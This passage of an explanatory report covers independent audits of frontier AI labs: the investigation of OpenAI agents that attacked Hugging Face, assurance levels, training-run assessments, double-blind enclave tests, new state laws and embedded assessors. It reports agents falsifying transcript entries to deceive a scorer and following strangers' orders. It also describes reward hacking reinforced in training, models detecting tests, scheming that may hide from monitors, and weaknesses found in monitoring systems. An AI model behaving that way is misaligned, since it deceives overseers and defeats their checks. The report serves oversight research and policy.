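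Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 percent, while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. The falsifications that investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An assessor who receives a complete, unedited log from an honest company may therefore still be reading false entries.

### What the staff could give the investigators

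The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on its staff for every file. On the first visit they started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then asked for more and received about 200. The full contents of the message board, about 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

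On the second visit, they tested how complete the material was by picking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the author of only three of those among the transcripts they had. They wrote in their second draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could inspect. They already had some of these. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them and linked six more to a particular agent. They estimated that they now had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. They did not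 learn until this third visit that agents had falsified some of the records.

The investigation depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill. Nine of the company's researchers talked to the investigators at some length during a crisis. OpenAI raised the limit on how fast the investigators could process data to ten times its original level, and its staff confirmed a finding that made their own first selection look poor. None of the agreed terms the investigators describe required OpenAI to invite them back. An outsider with a court order and hostile witnesses might have obtained 285 transcripts without learning what they represented.

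But the staff's honesty could not have revealed that most of the activity was missing. The people who assembled the first set had searched for signs of the intrusion, a sensible method, and nothing suggests that they meant to mislead anyone. Only a random sample showed how much their method had missed. The investigators' right to publish the limits of their evidence probably helped too, since OpenAI had at first preferred to go ahead without the broader data and changed course after two drafts described the gaps.

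The investigators had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and the first week of July. They could not run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* sets out what METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data. The investigators could do neither, though they had good transcripts and willing witnesses.

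The investigators also had to trust an AI model with most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's deceptive act was deceptive. The investigators spot-checked its work and found no deliberate lies, but they doubt they would have recognised one. A model from another developer might have been a better choice.

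The limits on scope mattered most when a witness offered a useful lead. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. The investigators could not pursue this because training was outside their scope. OpenAI did examine the training. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, it found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". This may be the most important finding about the incident, because it concerns whether the next model will behave in the same way, but the only evidence for it is OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

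OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private version, and they paraphrased others. They were allowed to describe the general terms of the arrangement, and they state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. That statement is useful because readers otherwise cannot judge what is missing.

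In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that concern about future access affected their judgement when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their conclusions. Any assessor who needs the company's permission to return will feel the same pressure. Staff who help outsiders also take risks, and OpenAI has since dismissed the employee who was its contact for the investigation.

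A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, with a law to compel it if necessary. Such an agency could have pursued the lead about training, but it is less certain that it could have started within ten days of the discovery, as these three did.

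In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a similar review of its own incidents, in which METR would see all the transcripts and be able to run the models involved. That is more access than OpenAI's investigators had. METR was still investigating in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

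## What an outside audit has to see, and what the law requires

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not examine how OpenAI had trained its agents, so outsiders have only the company's own account of that. Suppose another developer announces that no dangerous behaviour appeared while it was training its latest model. An auditor has to make this claim specific before verifying it, because "dangerous behaviour" could mean many different things. In this example, the specific claim is that the model never cheated on a training task and tried to hide it.

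This narrower claim is still hard to verify because the auditor would have to show that something never happened. Although one clear example would refute the claim, finding none in a sample doesn't prove it. If she reads 300 training records, drawn at random from a million, and finds no hidden cheating, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the records contain any. There could still be almost 10,000 records with hidden cheating, and even that estimate assumes she would have recognised it.

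### Following the claim through the evidence

The finished model is the easiest thing to examine. The auditor can give it tasks where cheating would help it succeed and see what it does. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is so hard to follow that nobody can predict what it would do in other situations. Otherwise, a good test of the finished model should find the problem.

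Models also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release or make it lose some abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of these samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it knew about the test, compared with none of the comparison samples. An auditor who sees only the finished model has to trust that it behaves the same way outside tests, that it is the version on sale, and that no worse behavior appeared and then disappeared earlier in training.

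To check that last point she needs checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Apollo thinks that a tendency to scheme might appear partway through training and then disappear from view before the end. According to MINT Lab's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, Apollo later studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40 percent of the time, and a late one did so 87 percent of the time. A model can evidently change a great deal during training, but this tendency grew, so it isn't an example of what Apollo fears, and testing the late checkpoint alone would have revealed it. The auditor also relies on the developer to hand over every checkpoint it saved, and the model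 may have cheated between two of them.

Checkpoints let an auditor test how a model behaves on the auditor's own tasks, but the developer's claim is about how the model behaved on its training tasks. Developers train a model partly on example answers to imitate and partly on tasks where a program grades and rewards its attempts. To check the claim, the auditor would need the examples, the tasks, the grading programs and the records of the model's attempts. Only these can show whether the model cheated in training and was rewarded for it. The developer may not know either. MINT Lab reports that Anthropic checked the training tasks for Claude Mythos Preview in advance and monitored the training itself, but had "not quantified the effectiveness" of these checks, which missed some faulty tasks until after the model had trained on them. A developer's honest statement that no dangerous behaviour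 appeared may therefore mean only that its monitors flagged none.

The auditor also has to know that she has seen all of the training, which computing logs can help her check. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days, and the work it has declared accounts for 950,000. The other 50,000 could be idle time, or a hidden training run on 2,500 chips for 20 days. She can spot this gap only if the developer has declared all its chips and the logs are genuine. Brundage and colleagues warn that such accounting is technically difficult, and that in shallower audits the auditor will probably have to take claims about computing on trust.

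Decision records matter because engineers intervene during training. When something goes wrong, they may return to an earlier checkpoint and repair a faulty grader, or add examples of better behaviour. Apollo points out that each correction can be reasonable while the corrections together do harm. If engineers keep responding to alarming reasoning by adding examples of nicer-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write nicer-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. Later training records would then look clean because the engineers had removed the warning signs. A complete log of what they saw and changed would reveal this.

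Where they didn't, the auditor has to ask them. Interviews depend on people's memories and willingness to talk, but she can compare the answers with other evidence. If an engineer mentions a training run in March and the computing records show none, either the engineer or the records must be wrong.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels show how much of this evidence an audit covers, and therefore how much its readers still have to assume.

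| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What she still assumes | Deception it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers and written reasoning from several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; an organisation chart; written statements about training | That the company's statements are true | None that is deliberate |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; computing records; internal safety documents; interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving her | Selective reporting of favourable tests |
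| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside every model; training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety; any system or decision she asks about | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips and inspections without warning | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to the designers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

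At AAL-1, the auditor has almost nothing except the developer's written statement to support the claim that no dangerous behaviour appeared in training. She might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular ability, but she could miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and she would not learn whether staff follow the documents she reads.

An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests herself. She also compares statistical patterns in the answers of the audited model and the one on sale, to confirm that they are the same model. These checks would catch a developer that ran ten tests and published the best three, or one whose staff ignored the release checklist. They would probably miss a hidden training run, because she sees only samples. An auditor needs AAL-3 or higher to see the whole training record, and without it she could say little about what never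 happened in training.

AAL-4 draws on arms control. Brundage and colleagues think it may be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other will cheat if it can. Several audit teams would work without sharing tools or suppliers, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power.

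The investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. It lasted six days, shorter than an AAL-1 audit, and did not cover training, but the investigators read the agents' raw reasoning and talked to staff.

Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and, with some investment, could reach AAL-2 by about mid-2026. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought large investments soon might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

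Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. For a developer that takes in $500 million a year, $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue, so the lack of tools and trained people is probably a bigger obstacle than the price. The levels rank audits by access and method but don't give a detection probability for each, so a buyer can't tell how many more faults an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit.

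### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens, and any of them could apply to the classifier that blocks 98 percent of attack requests.

The auditor might examine only the safest product. A developer usually has many versions of a model, including research copies, previews for partners and tools for its own staff, and some may have no classifier. Or she might test a version that changes the following week, when somebody relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse to plan an attack but complete each of ten harmless-looking steps for a program that combines them. A company may also protect its public product well but secure its stored model poorly, so that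 a thief could copy the model and run it without the classifier. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading developers have had research secrets stolen.

They therefore want auditors to study a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. Knowing who wrote a document, and what the writer stood to gain from it, helps an auditor decide how far to believe it. The incidents of 2026 support this broader approach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Claude models that broke into three organisations both came out of internal tests, so auditors who examined only the products on sale would have had no reason to look at the faulty test environments.

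A broader audit leaves an auditor with a fixed number of weeks less time for each thing she examines. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is still no standard method for combining findings about models, chips and management into one judgement about a company. They suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for different parts. This helps with expertise, but she must still decide how much a badly run safety committee should count against good test results.

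Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend examining management and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing each release or serious incident as it happens, and monitoring settings automatically. A report should list the conditions its conclusions depend on and lapse if any of them stops holding. For example, a favourable finding about a classifier should expire as soon as the operator loosens the classifier's settings.

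### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

An audit requires trust partly because of how outsiders test models. An auditor usually sends her questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can see them. If the questions end up in the next model's training data, even by accident, that model may do well because it was trained on them. She could avoid this by running the model on her own computers, but developers almost never hand over a copy of their most valuable product.

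*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model's owner didn't have to reveal the model and the evaluator didn't have to reveal its questions. The test ran in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key derived from numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to before sending in its encrypted material. The enclave then runs the test and releases the agreed results.

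When each side has to bring code that it wants to keep secret, that code could copy the other side's material and send it out. The proposed solution is to limit the hidden parts to a list of approved basic operations, such as adding two sets of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. If the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only these operations, the auditor can safely approve code she hasn't read.

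In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage runs, used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report. Singapore's government AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. MINT Lab notes that nobody published a score.

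Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tried something similar in 2024. They used an old public model, GPT-2, and public data, so neither side had a secret at risk, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic could also read the code that fed the questions to the model. The 2026 test protected real secrets but fell short of the design in three ways.

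- Some of Gemini's code stayed secret without the protection of the approved list. Rebuilding the model from openly available parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code and accepted the test anyway.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system inside the enclave. Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints, and an outside party checks the building process, but each build requires private signing keys. AVERI could confirm that a fingerprint matched without being able to recreate the software behind it.
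- Google's own services signed and verified the report that told AVERI what the enclave was running.

An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that owns the computers, as long as that company doesn't collude with the chip maker. In this test, Google owned the computers and the model, had written code that AVERI couldn't inspect, and vouched for the enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), on Google DeepMind's website, that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is probably true, but AVERI had to trust Google not to defeat the protection on purpose. The test did make an accidental leak much less likely, which is valuable because careless handling of test questions is probably more common than theft. Half of the 30 people who wrote the technical report work at Google, so an attempt by hostile outsiders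 to break into the enclave would be better evidence of its security. Google could also let an auditor run its model in an enclave on a rival's computers, which would show how much Google trusts the method.

The chip's signature also covers the software in the enclave, but it doesn't prove that the model Google loaded was the one its customers use, so an auditor would still have to compare the two models' answers. Trask and colleagues found that the effort spent on legal agreements and code reviews was a bigger obstacle than computing power, and they hope that standard procedures will eventually remove most of it.

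A double-blind test of a finished model can't settle a claim about its training, though similar methods might. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders can query private training data without seeing it.

### Looking inside a training run

Apollo wants outside assessments of training to become routine, and proposes three tiers of access. In checkpoint evaluations, the assessor tests copies of the model saved partway through training, but sees none of the training data. She can either send the developer a fixed set of tests to run and rely on the developer to return all the results, or query the checkpoints herself and follow up on strange answers. In data inspections, she sees the example answers, the graded tasks and the records of the model's attempts. In process reviews, she reads the developer's log of what went wrong during training and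 what the engineers did about it.

Inspecting the data can also reveal why a model misbehaved. A single faulty set of examples is fairly easy to replace, but a tendency that hundreds of tasks each slightly encourage is much harder to remove. Apollo Research worries that a developer's own staff will be under pressure to conclude that a failure was easy to diagnose and fix, and considers this a good reason to have an outsider inspect the data.

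Apollo distinguishes two kinds of secret that need different protection. A rival would need a huge number of a model's reasoning records to copy its abilities, so a developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much leaves. An improvement to the training method may take one sentence to explain, and an assessor who has read it can't forget it. Confidentiality agreements, the usual protection, only deter the assessor from repeating it.

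For this reason Apollo suggests starting with small pilots. A developer might share only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or let assessors practise on an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value. The developer could also run the assessor's grading instructions on its own data and send back the scores. Assessors could learn what to look for from these pilots, but they couldn't verify that dangerous behaviour never appeared in a new model's training, because each pilot leaves out most of the record.

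Assessments like these could run during training, so they need not delay a release the way tests of a finished model can. Apollo doubts that the bugs they find would justify them, because developers already look hard for faults that make a product worse. It expects outsiders to be most useful at finding problems that developers have less reason to look for.

The scientific case is less certain than the case for access. Apollo thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training than afterwards, but says it is very uncertain about this. No confirmed schemer has appeared outside experiments, so assessors can't be sure what one looks like, and nobody knows how much correction during training is too much. MINT Lab cites a comment by Alex Mallen, who finds it somewhat more plausible that scheming would arise while a model is in use, where a study of its training would miss it. Apollo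 also has a stake in the proposal, because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. Still, a developer that claims to know what happened in training must already have most of the records, and an assessor could start with those.

### What developers offer, and what access costs them

Developers accept much of the case for outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, sees a role for assessors who use their own methods to test a developer's safety conclusions, and for others who add skills or staff the developer lacks.

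OpenAI's playbook focuses on what makes an outside test valid. It asks assessors to state exactly what claim a test supports, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and faulty questions. Two of its examples show that tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the model's performance on hacking exercises improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising, so a test with the smaller budget would have underestimated it. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating.

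OpenAI also gives METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning, and asks outsiders who test its models' abilities to include a baseline run with its Codex software, since many customers use it. That is sensible advice, but an assessor who depends on a developer for both the software and the instructions may miss the same problems the developer misses. Running the same tests with her own software as well would show whether the developer's advice had changed the results.

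Some experiments are too large for outsiders to run. *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that OpenAI asked assessors to review the methods and evidence of certain worst-case experiments, because few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and expertise to run them. The reviewers pointed out gaps, which OpenAI says it addressed. Reviewers can find mistakes in reasoning this way, but they have to take the developer's results as given. If they could also choose one experiment for OpenAI to repeat in front of them, they would depend less on its records.

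Deeper access creates security risks. Brundage and colleagues warn that it could expose models and business secrets to leaks, theft or sabotage, and that export controls may limit what foreign auditors can see. Developers may also worry that an auditor who works for several rivals will carry ideas from one to another. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) also lists security and confidentiality risks among the main challenges of outside assessment, along with the shallow access most assessors get today.

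How much auditors add to the risk of a leak depends on how many people already know the secret. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so five auditors would add at most 2.5 percent to the number of people who could leak one. For a training method that ten engineers know, the same five auditors would add 50 percent. A small audit firm might also be easier to break into than the developer. Examining the material at the developer's offices reduces that danger, but an auditor who can't take copies away can't recheck her work later or show it to anyone who doubts her conclusions.

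### Illinois, Europe and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require developers to hire outside auditors, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. California and New York also have safety laws for the most advanced models, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

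| Rule | Date | What it provides | Who must accept an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later | A yearly independent audit of compliance | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Already in effect | Adequate access, information and time for qualified independent evaluators | Developers that have signed the Code |
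| California SB 813 | 1 January 2028 | State certification of verification organisations | Nobody, as the scheme is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | 1 January 2029 | A public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct | Nobody, as the duties fall on auditors |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's safety provisions. These require the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The framework must explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but the Act lets the developer choose them. A developer with lax rules could therefore follow them and pass the audit.

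The same provisions forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a developer claimed that no dangerous behaviour had appeared in training, an auditor might have to consider whether the claim was misleading under these provisions. But the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer whose monitors had simply missed the behaviour would probably not have broken it.

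Auditors may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The audit provisions don't mention checkpoints, training data or interviews, and a developer could argue that checking compliance requires none of them. The developer may also require auditors to work at its offices and may restrict note-taking and copying. According to the Daily Herald, lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of business secrets after Anthropic and others raised concerns. The Act's wording is broad enough to permit an AAL-2 audit but doesn't clearly require one. Auditors must also follow generally accepted standards, which are still at an early stage for frontier AI.

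Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state emergency agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy. Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators, who could then judge whether the redactions were honest. The Illinois auditor must at least describe her methods and the information she reviewed, which should help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

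The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that gained $20 million from a breach, as in the earlier invented example, and kept that gain after paying a $1 million fine would still be $19 million ahead, even if the state were certain to catch it. The damage to a developer's reputation from a bad report could cost it more than the fine.

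According to MINT Lab, AVERI believes the EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to give qualified outside evaluators what they need. The Code's requirements therefore apply sooner than Illinois's and explicitly cover access, but only for companies that chose to sign.

California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal mainly with the supply of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on the same day, CIO Dive reported, and SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework for organisations that assess AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency must certify such organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's website. Under AB 1405, the same agency must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029.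 From that date, auditors must register before they sell or carry out an audit that the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Illinois developers will need auditors a year before the register has to open, so some of the first compulsory audits may come from firms that no state has certified or registered.

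## Assessors working inside the company

The Illinois audits will not begin until 2028, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already started letting outside assessors work in their offices. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised that Anthropic would take in embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same day that his company would also take in embedded assessors and give them "employee-like access".

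An employee can usually read internal documents, message her colleagues and hear about a problem over lunch, but she can't publish any of it. An embedded assessor needs much of the same access, along with the right to publish. Most of the argument since September has been about how to combine the two.

### How an embedded assessment runs

Suppose an assessor joins the developer whose classifier lets requests through when traffic is heavy. She doesn't know about the fault yet. She and the company first agree on a scope, which sets out the questions she may investigate and the models and dates they cover. If the scope is "the accuracy of the classifier", she may never look at the servers, where the fault lies. The company then gives her a laptop and accounts on its systems. Using the laptop means that secret files stay on the company's equipment, but it may also let the company see which files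 she opens.

The assessor reads documents, talks to staff and runs her own tests, perhaps sending attack requests during the busiest hour of the day. When she finds that the classifier fails under heavy traffic, she writes a draft, and the company checks it for mistakes and for anything it wants to keep secret. The company might reasonably ask her to remove the exact traffic level at which the classifier fails, because an attacker could use it. She then publishes the rest.

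Goodwill matters most in the middle of this process. A contract can guarantee the assessor an account, but it can't make the engineer who chose the time limit mention it, or make anyone tell her which of the company's hundreds of logs is worth reading. Terms about publication are easier to enforce, especially those she can use without the company's help, such as a right to state that the company removed two pages. A promise not to withhold documents merely because they are embarrassing is much weaker, because she can't dispute the reason for withholding a document without knowing what it contains.

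If the company breaks its promises to an assessor, a lawsuit would probably take longer than the assessment, and quitting would end her access. A public complaint is the more realistic remedy, so her other rights depend heavily on her right to complain publicly.

### METR's earlier reviews at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its staff began working inside the company. It first reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Claude models might sabotage people's work (METR, 2025). The public version included much of Anthropic's evidence, so outsiders could follow a good part of the argument. In March 2026, METR read the unredacted version of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). With the full text, METR could check whether Anthropic had cut the damaging parts, which readers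 of the public version could not do.

That month METR also described an early form of embedded work, in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that dealt with AI models automating AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used a model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions. This criticism was useful, but METR still needed Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research.

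METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a different procedure. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. Approval and redaction can produce the same text, but if a company does nothing, a fact that needs its approval stays secret, while METR can publish a fact that the company only has a right to redact.

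### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating with assessors over who would control publication. In a story carried by CNA, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to one person familiar with them.

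On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may question them in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

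Press accounts differ on METR's access to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, meaning the design of the model itself. The longer Reuters story describes all three as off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter version of that story, lists them as subjects that Anthropic may redact, and so does UA.News. If Anthropic can only redact architecture, METR can read a design document and draw conclusions from it, even though the public never sees the document. If architecture is off limits, METR could miss a danger that comes from the design, such as a change that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

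METR is so far the only assessor with this level of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, assessors investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- In the top tier, they have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

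SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting a new partner on a small task makes sense, but it means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to move it to a higher tier, and that can block the review in the meantime. Anthropic is also arranging model tests with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and discussing assessments with others, including Hugging Face.

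### OpenAI's pilot and its November agreements

OpenAI tried an embedded assessment before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that somebody accompanied them on site and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI later reported that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers did not verify the fixes.

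OpenAI received a private 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. METR had more freedom after an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Its employee Lucas Sato could list what METR had removed, including details of a checklist and some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and state that none of it affected the conclusions. METR and Redwood described the pilot publicly on 22 October, 72 days after it ended, and said they expected more transparency in future.

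OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research at length. Apollo will send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer.
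- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of how its engineers intervened in training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, this gives Apollo some of each kind of training access it had called for, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

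METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records. This partly addresses a limitation of the Hugging Face investigation, which could not cover training. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

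The other two agreements are narrower or vaguer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, a research group that studies how AI models behave, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help to debug them. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing. That work may well improve the models while revealing little about OpenAI to outsiders.

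The best-documented arrangements, including a METR study of Anthropic that ended in October, differ most in what the assessors may publish.

| Term | METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | METR's October agreement with Anthropic | METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Equivalent to about 2.5 full-time people | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Duration | 11 weeks | No end date announced | 3 weeks | 4 months |
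| Access | Internal data on models, computing and staffing, but not free use of systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Internal code and documents, with an escort | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records |
| Staff interviews | About 15 | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others |
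| Company veto | None on the main conclusions | None | Public summary only | None on conclusions, but limits on using staff conversations |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Right to contest redactions | METR may disclose them and say whether its findings depended on them | METR may question them publicly | None, as the assessors could not disclose them | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

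### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

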